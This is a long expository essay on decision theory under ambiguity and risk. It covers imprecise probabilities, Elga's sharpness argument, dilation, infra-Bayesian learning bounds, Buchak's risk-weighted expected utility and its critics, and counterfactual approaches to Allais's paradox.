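Savage thought his theory applied only to small worlds, where an agent can consider in advance how she would respond to anything she might learn. Ken Binmore agrees, and in *A Minimal Extension of Bayesian Decision Theory* (2016) he proposes as small a change as possible to extend the theory to large worlds. Measurable events, such as drawing a red ball, keep their ordinary probabilities. Any other event has a lower probability, which is the highest probability of a measurable event inside it, and an upper probability, which is the lowest probability of a measurable event containing it. Drawing a black ball, for example, has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3. The event's value is a weighted average of the two.

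Binmore argues that any weights other than equal ones are irrational. One attraction of equal weights is easy to calculate. If the lower probability has weight w, the values of an event and its opposite add up to

1 + (1 − 2w)·(upper − lower).

The values of an event and its complement are guaranteed to sum to 1 only if w is 1/2. With w = 3/4, black has a value of 1/6 and "not black" has a value of 1/2. An agent who values money linearly would value the two bets separately at a total of about $67, although owning both guarantees her $100.

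With equal weights, black is worth 1/3, the same as red, so Binmore's agent doesn't have Ellsberg's preferences, but she still isn't maximizing expected utility. In an urn with three colours in completely unknown proportions, each colour has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1, so its value is 1/2. "Black or yellow" also gets 1/2, so a bet on both colours is worth no more than a bet on black alone. This is hard to accept, and it suggests that requiring the values of an event and its complement to sum to 1 is not enough.

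### Refusing a guaranteed gain

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational agent must have exact probabilities, because there is no acceptable rule for acting without them. The paper opens with a case that makes sets of probabilities look reasonable. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Putting the chance that the next object is toothpaste at 54 per cent, or at any other exact figure, seems arbitrary.

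The argument uses two bets on some claim, for example that it will rain tomorrow:

- Bet A: lose $10 if it rains, win $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B: win $15 if it rains, lose $10 if it doesn't.

The agent knows that she will get both offers, one straight after the other, and that her opinion about rain won't change in between. She cares only about money and values each dollar equally. Taking both bets guarantees her $5, so it would be irrational to refuse both. An agent with a single probability p for rain never refuses both, because bet A is worth 15 − 25p to her and bet B is worth 25p − 10. These add up to 5, so at least one is positive.

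Now suppose her probability for rain ranges from 10 to 80 per cent. Bet A is then worth between −5 and 12.5, and bet B between −7.5 and 10. If she considers each bet separately, she should refuse both under the maxmin rule.

Elga originally said that the example refutes Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, among others, but withdrew that claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) after Teddy Seidenfeld, Sahlin and Paul Weirich objected. A maxmin agent who looks ahead sees that if she takes A, she will also want B, because it turns a possible loss into a certain gain of $5. If she refuses A, she will refuse B too and get nothing. She therefore takes both. She misses the $5 only if she doesn't know that B is coming, and it is not obviously irrational to miss an opportunity she could not foresee.

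The example still works against more permissive rules such as E-admissibility. These allow her to refuse A because rain might be 80 per cent likely, then refuse B because it might be only 10 per cent likely. Elga considers several repairs. She could always use the midpoint of her range, here 45 per cent, but then she should pay up to $45, and no more, for a ticket worth $100 if it rains. If her evidence can't support an exact probability, it is odd for it to support an exact price. Alternatively, refusing A could narrow her range to between 60 and 80 per cent, so that she takes B. But then wearing a raincoat could make her more confident of rain, although her choice of coat tells her nothing about the weather.

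She could also refuse A, plan to take B, and stick to the plan. Elga objects that the results of taking or refusing B are the same whether or not someone offered her A first. If she cares only about those results, rationality can't require her to take B in one case and not in the other, and "don't break plans" has no more authority than "don't break mirrors". He rejects a ban on irrational sequences of choices for the same reason.

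Gustafsson's money pump relies on this same assumption, that only the options still open matter. Petersen's answer can be given here too, that the agent's earlier refusal settles a choice her beliefs leave open. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele 2014) likewise replies that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Elga's argument therefore persuades mainly those who already deny that plans can be reasons for a choice.

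### When news widens the set

Evidence can make an agent's probabilities less precise, whichever way it turns out. Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied this effect, known as dilation, in 1993. Suppose an urn contains only black and yellow balls, and the proportion q of black balls could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone draws a ball and tosses a fair coin. A friend will tell the agent whether the two match, meaning heads with black or tails with yellow.

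Before the friend speaks, heads and a match each have a probability of exactly 1/2, the latter because ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½. The probability of heads becomes ½q / ½ = q if the friend reports a match, and 1 − q if the friend reports no match. Either way, the probability of heads now ranges from 0 to 1.

This can make the agent pay to avoid information. Suppose that, after the friend has spoken, she can buy a ticket for $40 that pays $100 on heads. Without the news, the ticket is worth a net $10 to her. After either answer, its lowest value is −$40, so she will refuse it. If she foresees this, she will pay almost $10 to keep her friend quiet. In errata, Elga credits Seidenfeld with showing in 2004 that the maxmin rule can have this consequence.

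A defender can say that the wider range is correct. Once the agent knows there is a match, the coin landed heads if and only if the ball is black, and she has no idea how likely that is. This is a convincing account of what she should believe, but she still turns down a good ticket, and she could have foreseen that she would do so whatever her friend said. A resolute chooser avoids the loss by planning to buy the ticket either way, as in Allais's case.

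Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider offered another remedy in *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2003). They require the set C to be rectangular, which means that it contains every distribution formed by taking the chances of each piece of news from one member of C and the chances of everything else, given that news, from any member. The member used after the news may differ from one piece of news to the next. If C is rectangular and each member is updated by conditionalization, working backwards through a series of choices leads to the plan that looked best at the start.

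The original set in the coin example isn't rectangular. One member, q = 0, makes heads impossible after a match, and another, q = 1, makes heads impossible after a mismatch. Combining these conditional probabilities gives a probability function on which heads is impossible altogether, and the original set contains no such function. Making the set rectangular means adding all such combinations, so the probability of heads ranges from 0 to 1 from the beginning. The agent then never wants the ticket and has no reason to avoid the news. She is consistent, but only because she treats a coin she knows to be fair as if it might be certain to land tails. The condition also depends on what news she expects and in what order, so asking her friend a different question could require a different set. Epstein and Schneider's condition seems reasonable where the agent's ignorance concerns each stage separately,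 but here it requires her to disregard what she knows about the coin.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism applies the maxmin idea to agents that learn by acting. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, presented it in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, though they now recommend Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* to newcomers. They wanted to avoid an assumption behind the usual guarantees for Bayesian learning, that one of the learner's hypotheses describes its environment exactly. This is unrealistic when the environment contains the learner itself and others at least as complicated. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability functions that describes the environment only partially. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst case.

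The theory updates in a way that preserves the original plan. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain it for finite problems. Each member of the set has a probability function μ, a scale λ and an offset k, and gives a plan with payoff f the value λ·E_μ(f) + k. When the agent learns that event L occurred, she keeps only the part of μ inside L, but adds to k what the plan would have yielded, on average, outside L:

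k becomes k + λ·E_μ(payoff outside L).

A final rescaling doesn't affect her choices.

Suppose the agent planned to buy the ticket whatever her friend said, and the friend reports a match. The offset is what the mismatch branch would have contributed for each q, which is ½·(100(1 − q) − 40) = 30 − 50q. Buying now contributes ½·(100q − 40) = 50q − 20, so the total is 10 for every q. If she declines, only the offset remains, and its lowest value is −20. She therefore buys the ticket, as she planned. Ordinary conditionalization would have dropped the offset, and the lowest value of buying would have been −40.

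If the set has one member, the offset adds the same amount to every option, and the method reduces to Bayes' rule. Otherwise, her choice depends on what would have happened in a case she knows did not occur. The method builds resolute choice into the update, so anyone who thinks only the options still open to her matter will object to it. The update rule is older than infra-Bayesianism, and the notes to the podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* trace it to the paper *Updating ambiguous beliefs*.

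Aryal and colleagues tested a small implementation on bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among arms with unknown rewards. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in risky worlds the better arm could also cause a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent left open whether the world was risky, while the Bayesian agents started with a probability that it was. The table gives the median regret of agents that always took the arm they currently valued most. Regret is the shortfall from the best policy for the true world.

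| Share of risky worlds | Bayesian's initial probability of risk | Bayesian regret | Infra-Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

In the second row, 65 per cent of the Bayesian runs ended in catastrophe, against 4 per cent of the infra-Bayesian ones. The result shows the value of caution when a prior is badly wrong, but this prior was wrong by design, and a Bayesian could also have started out cautious. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent gave up reward for protection it rarely needed.

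### How well such agents can learn

The theoretical results concern a weaker kind of regret. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives an example in which a city sets its traffic lights each day. Residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but how these divide between the beach and the cinema changes unpredictably, perhaps in response to the lights. A hypothesis specifies the average number of trips and leaves the division open. In general, each hypothesis h assigns to each arm x a set h(x) of probability functions over outcomes, and an adversary may pick a different member every round. If h* is the true hypothesis, regret over T rounds is

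R = T·max_x min_{P in h*(x)} E_P(reward) − expected total reward.

Regret therefore compares the agent with someone who knows h* but not what the adversary will do. For a class of problems with linear structure, Kosoy proved that an agent can keep regret from growing faster than about √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average regret per round then shrinks roughly as 1/√T, so a hundred times as many rounds cut it to about a tenth.

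Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, developed a more general theory. They improved the linear bound so that it grows with the dimension of the hypothesis class instead of the square of that dimension. They also covered agents that move through a finite number of states in repeated episodes, where they reduced the growth of regret from about T^(2/3) to about √T. However, their algorithms may be too slow to run in practice.

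Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found that a learner can achieve regret of about √T in polynomial time in a special linear case where the arms and the outcomes each fill a Euclidean ball. They had mostly proved a T^(2/3) bound themselves, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T. Small changes, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle), make the problem NP-hard. For several of these variants, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent who already knows the true hypothesis.

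These guarantees still require the environment to fit one of the agent's hypotheses, although a hypothesis may now leave much of the environment undescribed. They also apply only to rounds or episodes that start afresh, so they don't cover an agent that can make a permanent mistake. The target is only the worst-case value, which may be far below what the agent could achieve in a more favorable environment. Appel and Kosoy point out that several hypotheses can be true at once, and that low regret on all of the true ones secures roughly the highest of their worst-case values. An agent can therefore benefit from a favorable environment, but only to the extent that one of its hypotheses describes what makes the environment favorable.

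## Risk-weighted expected utility

Ellsberg's urn is a problem for MEU because the agent doesn't know the probabilities. The usual preferences in Allais's lotteries don't fit MEU either, even though the agent knows all the probabilities. Most people prefer a₁, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, to a₂, an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. They also prefer a₄, $1 million for certain, to a₃, which offers an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.

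Let u(0), u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Under MEU, preferring a₁ to a₂ means that

0.1·u(5) + 0.9·u(0) > 0.11·u(1) + 0.89·u(0).

Subtracting 0.89·u(0) from both sides leaves 0.1·u(5) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(1). Preferring a₄ to a₃ means that

u(1) > 0.89·u(1) + 0.1·u(5) + 0.01·u(0),

and subtracting 0.89·u(1) leaves 0.11·u(1) > 0.1·u(5) + 0.01·u(0). The two results contradict each other, so no utilities for the three sums fit both preferences.

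A defender of MEU can call the preferences a mistake, or count the regret of losing a sure million as part of the outcome. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Lara Buchak argues instead that the preferences are rational and that MEU is too strict. Someone choosing between a₁ and a₂ will probably win nothing either way, so she may as well try for the larger prize, whereas choosing a₃ over a₄ means giving up a guaranteed million.

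### Weighting each step up

One can calculate an expected utility by starting from the worst outcome and adding each improvement, multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well. Buchak's rule does the same, but first applies a risk function r to the probability. If an act's utilities, from worst to best, are u₁ to uₙ, its risk-weighted expected utility is

REU(f) = u₁ + Σ r(probability of at least uᵢ)·(uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁), for i from 2 to n.

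The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p for every p, the rule is MEU. If r(p) is smaller than p, possible improvements count for less and the worst outcome counts for more.

Buchak's usual example is r(p) = p². A fair coin toss for 100 units or nothing is then worth (1/2)²·100 = 25 instead of 50, so the agent would rather have 30 for certain. With this function, the agent values a gamble at the expected utility of the worse of two independent plays, because the chance that both plays reach a given level of utility is the square of the chance that one does.

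Suppose that nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2.

| | REU with r(p) = p² | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.1²·2 = 0.02 | 0.1·2 = 0.2 |
| a₂ | 0.11²·1 = 0.0121 | 0.11·1 = 0.11 |
| a₃ | 0.99²·1 + 0.1²·1 = 0.9901 | 0.99·1 + 0.1·1 = 1.09 |
| a₄ | 1 | 1 |

The risk-weighted rule ranks a₁ above a₂ and a₄ above a₃, as most people do, while MEU ranks a₁ above a₂ and a₃ above a₄. In both pairs, the gamble for $5 million reduces the chance of winning anything by one percentage point. Under MEU, this reduction always lowers the weight on winning something by 0.01. Under Buchak's rule, it lowers that weight by 0.0021 when the chance falls from 11 to 10 per cent, but by 0.0199 when it falls from 100 to 99 per cent.

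The economist John Quiggin published the same formula in 1982, under the name "anticipated utility", as a theory of how people actually choose. Quiggin took the probabilities as given. Choquet expected utility doesn't require probabilities, but its weights on events don't separate what the agent believes from how cautious she is. Buchak separates the two by giving the agent both subjective probabilities and a risk function.

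Ranking the outcomes also solves the earlier problem with adjusting each probability separately. In that example, counting one half as 0.6 gave an even chance of 10 or 9 a score of 11.4, whereas starting from the worst outcome gives 9 + 0.6·1 = 9.6. If r is strictly increasing, the rule satisfies stochastic dominance.

### Two kinds of caution

Buchak describes two people who would each rather have $50 than toss a coin for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first, but he doesn't want to risk getting nothing. MEU can account for both preferences only if each person values the second $50 less than the first, which seems to be false of Bob.

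Matthew Rabin's calibration theorem, published in 2000, implies that, under MEU, someone who always declines an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 must also decline an even chance of losing $1,000, whatever she might win. Because she declines the first bet, the next $110 must be worth less to her than the last $100. If she never values an extra dollar more than the one before, a dollar must then lose at least one eleventh of its value to her with every $210 she gains. By the time she is $21,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was, so further winnings hardly count, however large they are.

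The theorem applies even if she is this cautious only below a certain level of wealth. If she declines an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 whenever she has less than $350,000, then with $340,000 she must decline an even chance of losing $4,000 or winning $635,670.

Risk-weighting avoids these results. Suppose Bob values every dollar equally and r(1/2) = 0.47. He declines the first bet, an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, because its risk-weighted value is −100 + 0.47·210 = −1.3. But he accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $1,130, because its value is −1,000 + 0.47·2,130 = 1.1.

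A defender of MEU can say that Bob is wrong to decline the small bet. Rabin's theorem doesn't refute this, but it makes ordinary caution about small bets hard to defend as a reasonable attitude to money. Buchak argues that utilities and probabilities don't settle how much a guarantee should count against a chance of something better. Under MEU, the answer is the same for everyone, whereas Buchak thinks it is up to each agent, just as her goals are. Buchak's argument depends on whether averaging needs a defence of its own. The usual defence is the independence axiom, which people with Allais's preferences already reject.

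### The weaker axiom

Buchak's representation theorem keeps completeness, transitivity and dominance, but weakens a requirement that maximum expected utility places on trade-offs. Four choices that depend on a fair coin illustrate the difference.

| Option A | Option B | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| $10 on heads, $150 on tails | $0 on heads, $170 on tails | Indifferent |
| $110 on heads, $150 on tails | $100 on heads, $170 on tails | Indifferent |
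| $10 on heads, $50 on tails | $0 on heads, $70 on tails | Indifferent |
| $110 on heads, $50 on tails | $100 on heads, $70 on tails | Option B |

Option A always pays $10 more on heads and $20 less on tails. Under MEU, the top two rows imply that going from $0 to $10 is worth as much as going from $100 to $110. The agent should therefore be indifferent in the last row if she is indifferent in the row above it.

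Someone who values every dollar equally and has r(1/2) = 1/3 has all four of these preferences. In the top three rows, heads is the worse result, so an extra $10 there raises the minimum. In the last row, heads is the better result, and the $20 loss lowers the minimum. Buchak compares this to thinking that one may take $20 from the best-off person to give $10 to the worst-off, but not the other way round.

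The weaker axiom, comonotonic trade-off consistency, requires trade-offs to be consistent only among gambles that rank the events in the same order. It does not constrain Allais's choices, because tickets 12 to 100 pay less than ticket 1 in a₂ and more in a₃.

Another axiom requires the agent's choice of which event to bet on to stay the same whatever the prizes. This rules out the possibility that she is a pessimist who thinks heads is more likely when it would be bad for her. From preferences that satisfy all the axioms, Buchak derives a unique probability function, a unique risk function, and utilities that are unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

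### Which risk functions are reasonable

Leaving r to the agent permits a wide range of behaviour, and some recent work examines the effect of adding further conditions. *Prudence and higher-order risk attitudes in the rank-dependent utility model* (Wang and Wu, 2025) considers prudence, an attitude associated with saving more when future income becomes less certain. It defines prudence by a refinement of stochastic dominance and proves that this condition rules out nearly every risk function, including p². The only risk functions left have r(p) = λp for every p below 1, and r(1) = 1. This is the cautious rule V from earlier, with k = 1 − λ, and it also fits Allais's choices. At k = 0.1, a₁ scores 0.18 against 0.099 for a₂, and a₄ scores 1 against 0.981 for a₃.

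*Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) allows infinite weights. With the function −log(1 − p), for example, the worst outcome has infinite weight, so the agent prefers whichever gamble has the better minimum. Unlike maximin, Easwaran's rule compares the other outcomes when the minimums are equal, so it respects stochastic dominance. It violates the two of Buchak's axioms that rule out infinite weights.

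### The sequential Allais problem

Briggs (2015), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, objects that preferences like Allais's can lead an agent to follow a dominated plan. In the example, Rhoda uses r(p) = p² and will choose between a₃ and a₄. Before she does, someone offers to tell her whether the lottery number exceeds 11, and to add a small bonus to whatever she wins. If the bonus is worth 0.005 units of utility, her decision tree looks like this:

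- Turn down the offer, then choose a₃ (worth 0.9901) or a₄ (worth 1).
- Accept the offer and hear the news.
  - If the number exceeds 11, she gets $1 million and the bonus whatever she chooses.
  - If the number is 11 or lower, she chooses between a certain $1 million, worth 1.005 with the bonus, and a 10/11 chance of $5 million, worth (10/11)²·2 + 0.005 = 1.658.

Rhoda foresees that she would gamble if she heard that the number was 11 or lower, so accepting the offer amounts to choosing a₃ with the bonus, which is worth 0.9951 to her now. If she is a sophisticated chooser, she turns the offer down and takes a₄, which is worth 1. But she could have had 1.005 for certain by accepting the offer and taking the million whatever she heard.

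She also turns down free information. Good proved that an agent following MEU never has reason to do this, and his proof relies on a plan being worth the average of the situations it leads to. If Rhoda accepts the information, she will end up in a situation worth either 1.005 or 1.658, yet she values the plan beforehand at 0.9951.

Buchak replies in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that the objection combines two incompatible pictures of an agent. If Rhoda is a series of selves, each of whom can only predict what the later ones will do, then none of them can choose the whole plan of accepting the bonus and later taking the million, so that plan was never available to her. Her selves are like two players in a game who each choose the best response to the other and reach a result that is worse for both, though neither is irrational. If Rhoda is instead a single agent who acts over time, she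 should be resolute, which means accepting the bonus and then taking the million.

Buchak concedes that someone who accepts the theory can't also accept both sophisticated choice and norms of rationality that apply to an agent over time. The appeal to separate selves also seems to undermine the money pump argument against cyclic preferences, because it implies that nobody is at fault when successive selves do badly together. Yet Buchak's own theory requires transitivity, which rules out cyclic preferences. Resolute choice is a better defence, though it requires Rhoda to take the million when, considering the choice afresh, she would rather gamble.

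Richard Pettigrew raises an objection that doesn't involve later choices. Suppose a bet on heads pays 100 or 0, a bet on tails does the reverse, and not betting pays 50. Under MEU, all three are worth 50, while Rhoda values each bet at 25 and not betting at 50. If the coin lands heads, the squared errors add up to 5,000 for MEU's values and 75² + 25² = 6,250 for Rhoda's. The totals are the same if it lands tails, so her values are further from the truth either way. Pettigrew proves that any valuation that departs from MEU is open to this objection. Buchak answers that the value of an act is a judgement of how well it serves the agent's aims, and need not be an estimate of what it will yield. Rhoda would also reject the scoring method, since she cares more about errors where the outcome is bad. I think that reply is fair, because counting all errors equally assumes the equal treatment of good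 and bad outcomes that she rejects.

### Background luck

Under MEU, an agent can replace any group of outcomes with its average utility without changing the value of the gamble. Under risk-weighting, replacing a group with its risk-weighted value can change the result. In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) consider a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2, which is worth 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9 if r(p) = p². An even chance of 0 or 1 is worth 1/4 on its own, but replacing those two outcomes with 1/4 lowers the value of the gamble to 4/9.

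Briggs argues that risk-weighted expected utility makes decisions harder to simplify. Buchak replies that an agent can still consider a group of outcomes separately if no outcome outside the group ranks between them. In Briggs's example, someone is deciding whether to buy a frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a free topping. She can consider the cursed cases separately, because they are all worse than the others, but she can't do this with the cases that include a topping.

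Because grouping matters, Buchak holds that the theory applies to final outcomes, which include everything the agent cares about. Thoma and Weisberg point out that $1 million is not a final outcome. The winner might fall ill or lose the money in a lawsuit, or her life might go better than she expected. They replace each prize with a normal distribution centered on its original utility, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and keep the risk function r(p) = p².

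| | Prizes alone | With background luck |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.02 | −0.073 |
| a₂ | 0.0121 | −0.079 |
| a₃ | 0.9901 | 0.900 |
| a₄ | 1 | 0.887 |

The agent now prefers a₃ to a₄, as MEU recommends. It helps to explain the reversal if we think of the rule as valuing each option by the average utility of the worse of two plays. Under a₄, both plays yield a life with $1 million, and the worse of two such lives averages 0.887. Under a₃, about 18 per cent of pairs combine a life with $1 million and a life with $5 million. The worse of these is nearly always the life with $1 million, so the average for these pairs rises to about 1. This gain, together with the chance that both plays yield $5 million, outweighs the 2 per cent chance that at least one play yields nothing.

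Making the agent more cautious doesn't restore the Allais pattern when the standard deviation is 0.2. Thoma and Weisberg tried r(p) = p^x for x from 1 to 10, and the agent starts to prefer a₂ to a₁ before she comes to prefer a₄ to a₃. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the pattern returns for x between 2.05 and almost 2.9, but she would have to be practically certain that bad luck couldn't cancel the benefit of the million. Even r(p) = p² is very cautious, because someone who values each dollar equally would have to decline an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299.

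A defender could say that money protects people from bad luck, so the spread should be smaller for larger prizes. Thoma and Weisberg tried standard deviations of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three prizes, and the agent still preferred a₃ to a₄, by 0.945 to 0.944. Some other combinations restore the pattern, but only with quite specific numbers. The agent could instead treat the prizes as final outcomes, but then her choice depends on how she frames the problem.

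The objection assumes normal distributions, and the theory might fare better under a more realistic model of people's lives. The objection doesn't show that risk-weighting is irrational, but it weakens the argument from Allais's choices, since people with those preferences face background luck too. The cautious rule V does no better, because if any life might end in the same disaster, every option has the same worst outcome and V ranks the options exactly as MEU does.

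### Weighting outcomes instead of ranks

Williamson and Bottomley (2024), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, object to both MEU and Buchak's theory. They object to Buchak's theory because it violates betweenness, which requires an agent who values two options equally to place the same value on a random choice between them. With r(p) = p², an even chance of 4 or 0 is worth 1, as much as a certain 1. If a coin decides which of the two the agent gets, she has a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/2 chance of 1 and a 1/4 chance of 0. This is worth 0.75² + 0.25²·3 = 0.75, so she would pay to avoid tossing a coin between two options she considers equally good.

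They also object that neither theory lets an agent's attitude to risk depend on the stakes. Bob values every dollar equally, so if he declines an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, he must also decline an even chance of losing $1 or winning $1.10.

Williamson and Bottomley favour weighted-linear utility. In its standard form, this rule gives each outcome x a weight w(x) that depends on the outcome itself and not on its rank:

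V(f) = Σ p(x)·w(x)·u(x) / Σ p(x)·w(x).

If all the weights are equal, this is MEU. A weight of 20 on winning nothing and 1 on each of the two prizes produces Allais's pattern with the same utilities as before. Then a₁ scores 0.2/18.1, or about 0.011, and a₂ scores 0.11/17.91, or about 0.006. The certain million scores 1, while a₃ scores 1.09/1.19, or about 0.92.

The rule satisfies betweenness because a mixture's score is a weighted average of the scores of the options in it. It can also account for the stakes by giving extra weight to ruinous losses but not to small ones. However, if the weights fall too quickly as outcomes improve, the rule violates dominance. Suppose that outcomes of 0 and 1 have a weight of 1, and an outcome of 1.1 has a weight of 0.5. An even chance of 1 or 0 scores 0.5, but raising the prize to 1.1 lowers the score to about 0.37.

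Betweenness is attractive as a norm, but *Violations of the betweenness axiom and nonlinearity in probability* (1994) reports that experimental subjects often violate it. Because betweenness is weaker than independence, an agent can satisfy it and still face the sequential Allais problem. With the weights above, the agent prefers a₁ to a₂. But if she learns that the number is 11 or lower, a 10/11 chance of $5 million scores only 0.67, so she takes the certain million instead. A sophisticated chooser with these weights would therefore pay to avoid learning this when choosing between a₁ and a₂, just as Rhoda would when choosing between a₃ and a₄.

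## Keeping the rule and describing outcomes more finely

Risk-weighting and weighted-linear utility both change the rule to fit Allais's choices. A defender of MEU can instead keep the rule and argue that the table of prizes doesn't fully describe the outcomes. Winning nothing in a₃, after turning down a guaranteed million, may feel much worse than winning nothing in a₁, where the agent would probably have won nothing anyway. If so, these are different outcomes and can have different utilities.

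Suppose that the three prizes still have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, but that winning nothing after passing up a sure million has a utility of −k. The other options keep their scores of 0.2, 0.11 and 1, while a₃ now scores

0.89·1 + 0.1·2 − 0.01·k = 1.09 − 0.01k.

This is less than 1 if k is more than 9, and MEU then recommends the common choices. That is a lot of regret, more than nine times the difference in utility between nothing and $1 million. But the threshold is lower if the agent values the larger prize less. If $5 million has a utility of 1.2 for her, k only has to exceed 1.

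The choices no longer violate the sure-thing principle, because a₁ and a₃ now have different outcomes on ticket 1. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, object that the principle survives only because it no longer applies. They also think the new description is incomplete. Someone who takes the sure million and then sees ticket 5 drawn has missed out on $5 million, and she may regret that too. Suppose regret is the utility she would have gained on the same ticket by choosing differently:

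| | 1 | 2–11 | 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ or a₃ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ or a₄ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The regrets are the same in both pairs, so they can't explain why she gambles in one and not the other. One well-known regret theory reproduces Allais's choices, but only by assuming that the two gambles use separate draws.

Disappointment works better because it compares what an act paid with what the same act might have paid. Suppose an outcome loses one unit of utility for every unit by which it falls short of the act's expected utility. Then a₁ scores 0.02 against 0.0121 for a₂, and a₄ scores 1 against 0.999 for a₃, which narrowly produces the common choices. But how the agent feels about one ticket now depends on what the other tickets would have paid, so her preferences among the monetary gambles still violate the sure-thing principle. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that neither feeling, once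 given a proper theory, both explains the choices and saves the principle.

### Pettigrew's reconciliation

Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, accepts the preferences that Buchak's theory permits and argues that MEU can accommodate all of them. An outcome becomes a pair, consisting of a prize and the act that yields it. The pair's utility is the prize's contribution to the act's risk-weighted value, divided by the probability of the prize. With r(p) = p², the calculation for a₃ is:

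| | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.1 |
| Original utility | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Contribution | 0 | 0.9701 | 0.02 |
| New utility | 0 | 1.09 | 0.2 |

Multiplying the new utilities by the probabilities gives back the contributions, which add up to 0.9901, Buchak's value for a₃. Every other act also keeps the value Buchak gives it, so the agent's ranking doesn't change. The blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) gives Pettigrew's objection about estimates of value as a reason not to depart from MEU.

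Buchak had doubted that any such scheme could be consistent, because an outcome's weight depends on its place in the ranking, and two outcomes with the same utility can be ranked in either order. Pettigrew solves this by pooling outcomes of equal utility before dividing by their probability.

Buchak grants this but raises another difficulty. In the table, $5 million from a₃ is worth less than $1 million from a₃, and even that ranking depends on where one puts the zero of the original utility scale. Lowering the original utilities to −1, 0 and 1 changes none of the agent's preferences, but Pettigrew's utilities become −1.99, 0 and 0.1, so $5 million is now worth more. Pettigrew's utilities therefore can't measure how much she wants the finer outcomes. Buchak's utilities and risk function each correspond to a recognizable pattern in the agent's preferences, whereas Pettigrew's utilities mix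 the two. This is a good objection to treating Pettigrew's utilities as an account of what the agent wants, though they still reproduce her choices.

### What would have happened otherwise

Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, also want finer outcomes, but they think it isn't enough to label an outcome "with regret" without explaining what the label has to do with the available acts. They start from Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which assigns a desirability to propositions, including propositions about what the agent does. A proposition's desirability is the average over the possible worlds in which it is true, weighted by how likely each world is if the proposition is true:

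Des(A) = Σ Des(w)·P(w given A).

For example, if going to Cardiff is worth 1, going to Bangkok is worth 0.75, and the two are equally likely, then "I am going to Cardiff or Bangkok" has a desirability of 0.875.

Peter Diamond raised a problem in 1967 that averaging utilities doesn't solve on its own. In Bradley and Stefánsson's version, a hospital has one kidney for two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally. Many people would rather toss a coin than give it directly to either patient. But if the only outcomes are "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it", the toss's expected utility is the average of their utilities, which can't be higher than both. Buchak's rule can't rank the toss above both options either, because an act's risk-weighted value is never higher than the utility of its best outcome.

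Bradley and Stefánsson therefore extend Jeffrey's theory to counterfactuals, propositions about what would have happened in other circumstances. If the coin lands heads and Bob gets the kidney, the outcome might be worth 1 if Ann would have got it on tails, and 0.8 if Bob would have got it either way. If outcomes where Ann gets the kidney are valued in the same way, tossing the coin is worth 1 and giving the kidney to either patient outright is worth 0.8.

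In Allais's case, winning nothing is worse if the agent would have been certain to win something by choosing differently. This combination of an actual and a counterfactual result now has the utility −k. The same method covers regret and fairness, although Bradley and Stefánsson admit that it doesn't explain why people care about what might have been.

Bradley and Stefánsson give up two assumptions that are easy to confuse. Ethical actualism holds that only what actually happens matters. Separability holds that the value of what would happen in one state doesn't depend on what would happen in another. Someone could accept separability and still care about what might have been, if she gave each counterfactual a fixed value of its own. Bradley and Stefánsson prove that, given the rest of Jeffrey's theory, each assumption is necessary for maximizing expected utility and the two together are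 sufficient.

They also prove that separability requires what would happen under one supposition to be probabilistically independent of what would happen under any supposition incompatible with it. But if you know that exactly one of two boxes contains a prize, learning that you would win by opening the left box should make you certain that you would lose by opening the right one. They take this as evidence against MEU. A defender can reply that the result concerns MEU as they translate it into claims about counterfactuals, and that Savage's agent only needs a probability for each state, such as the prize being in the left box.

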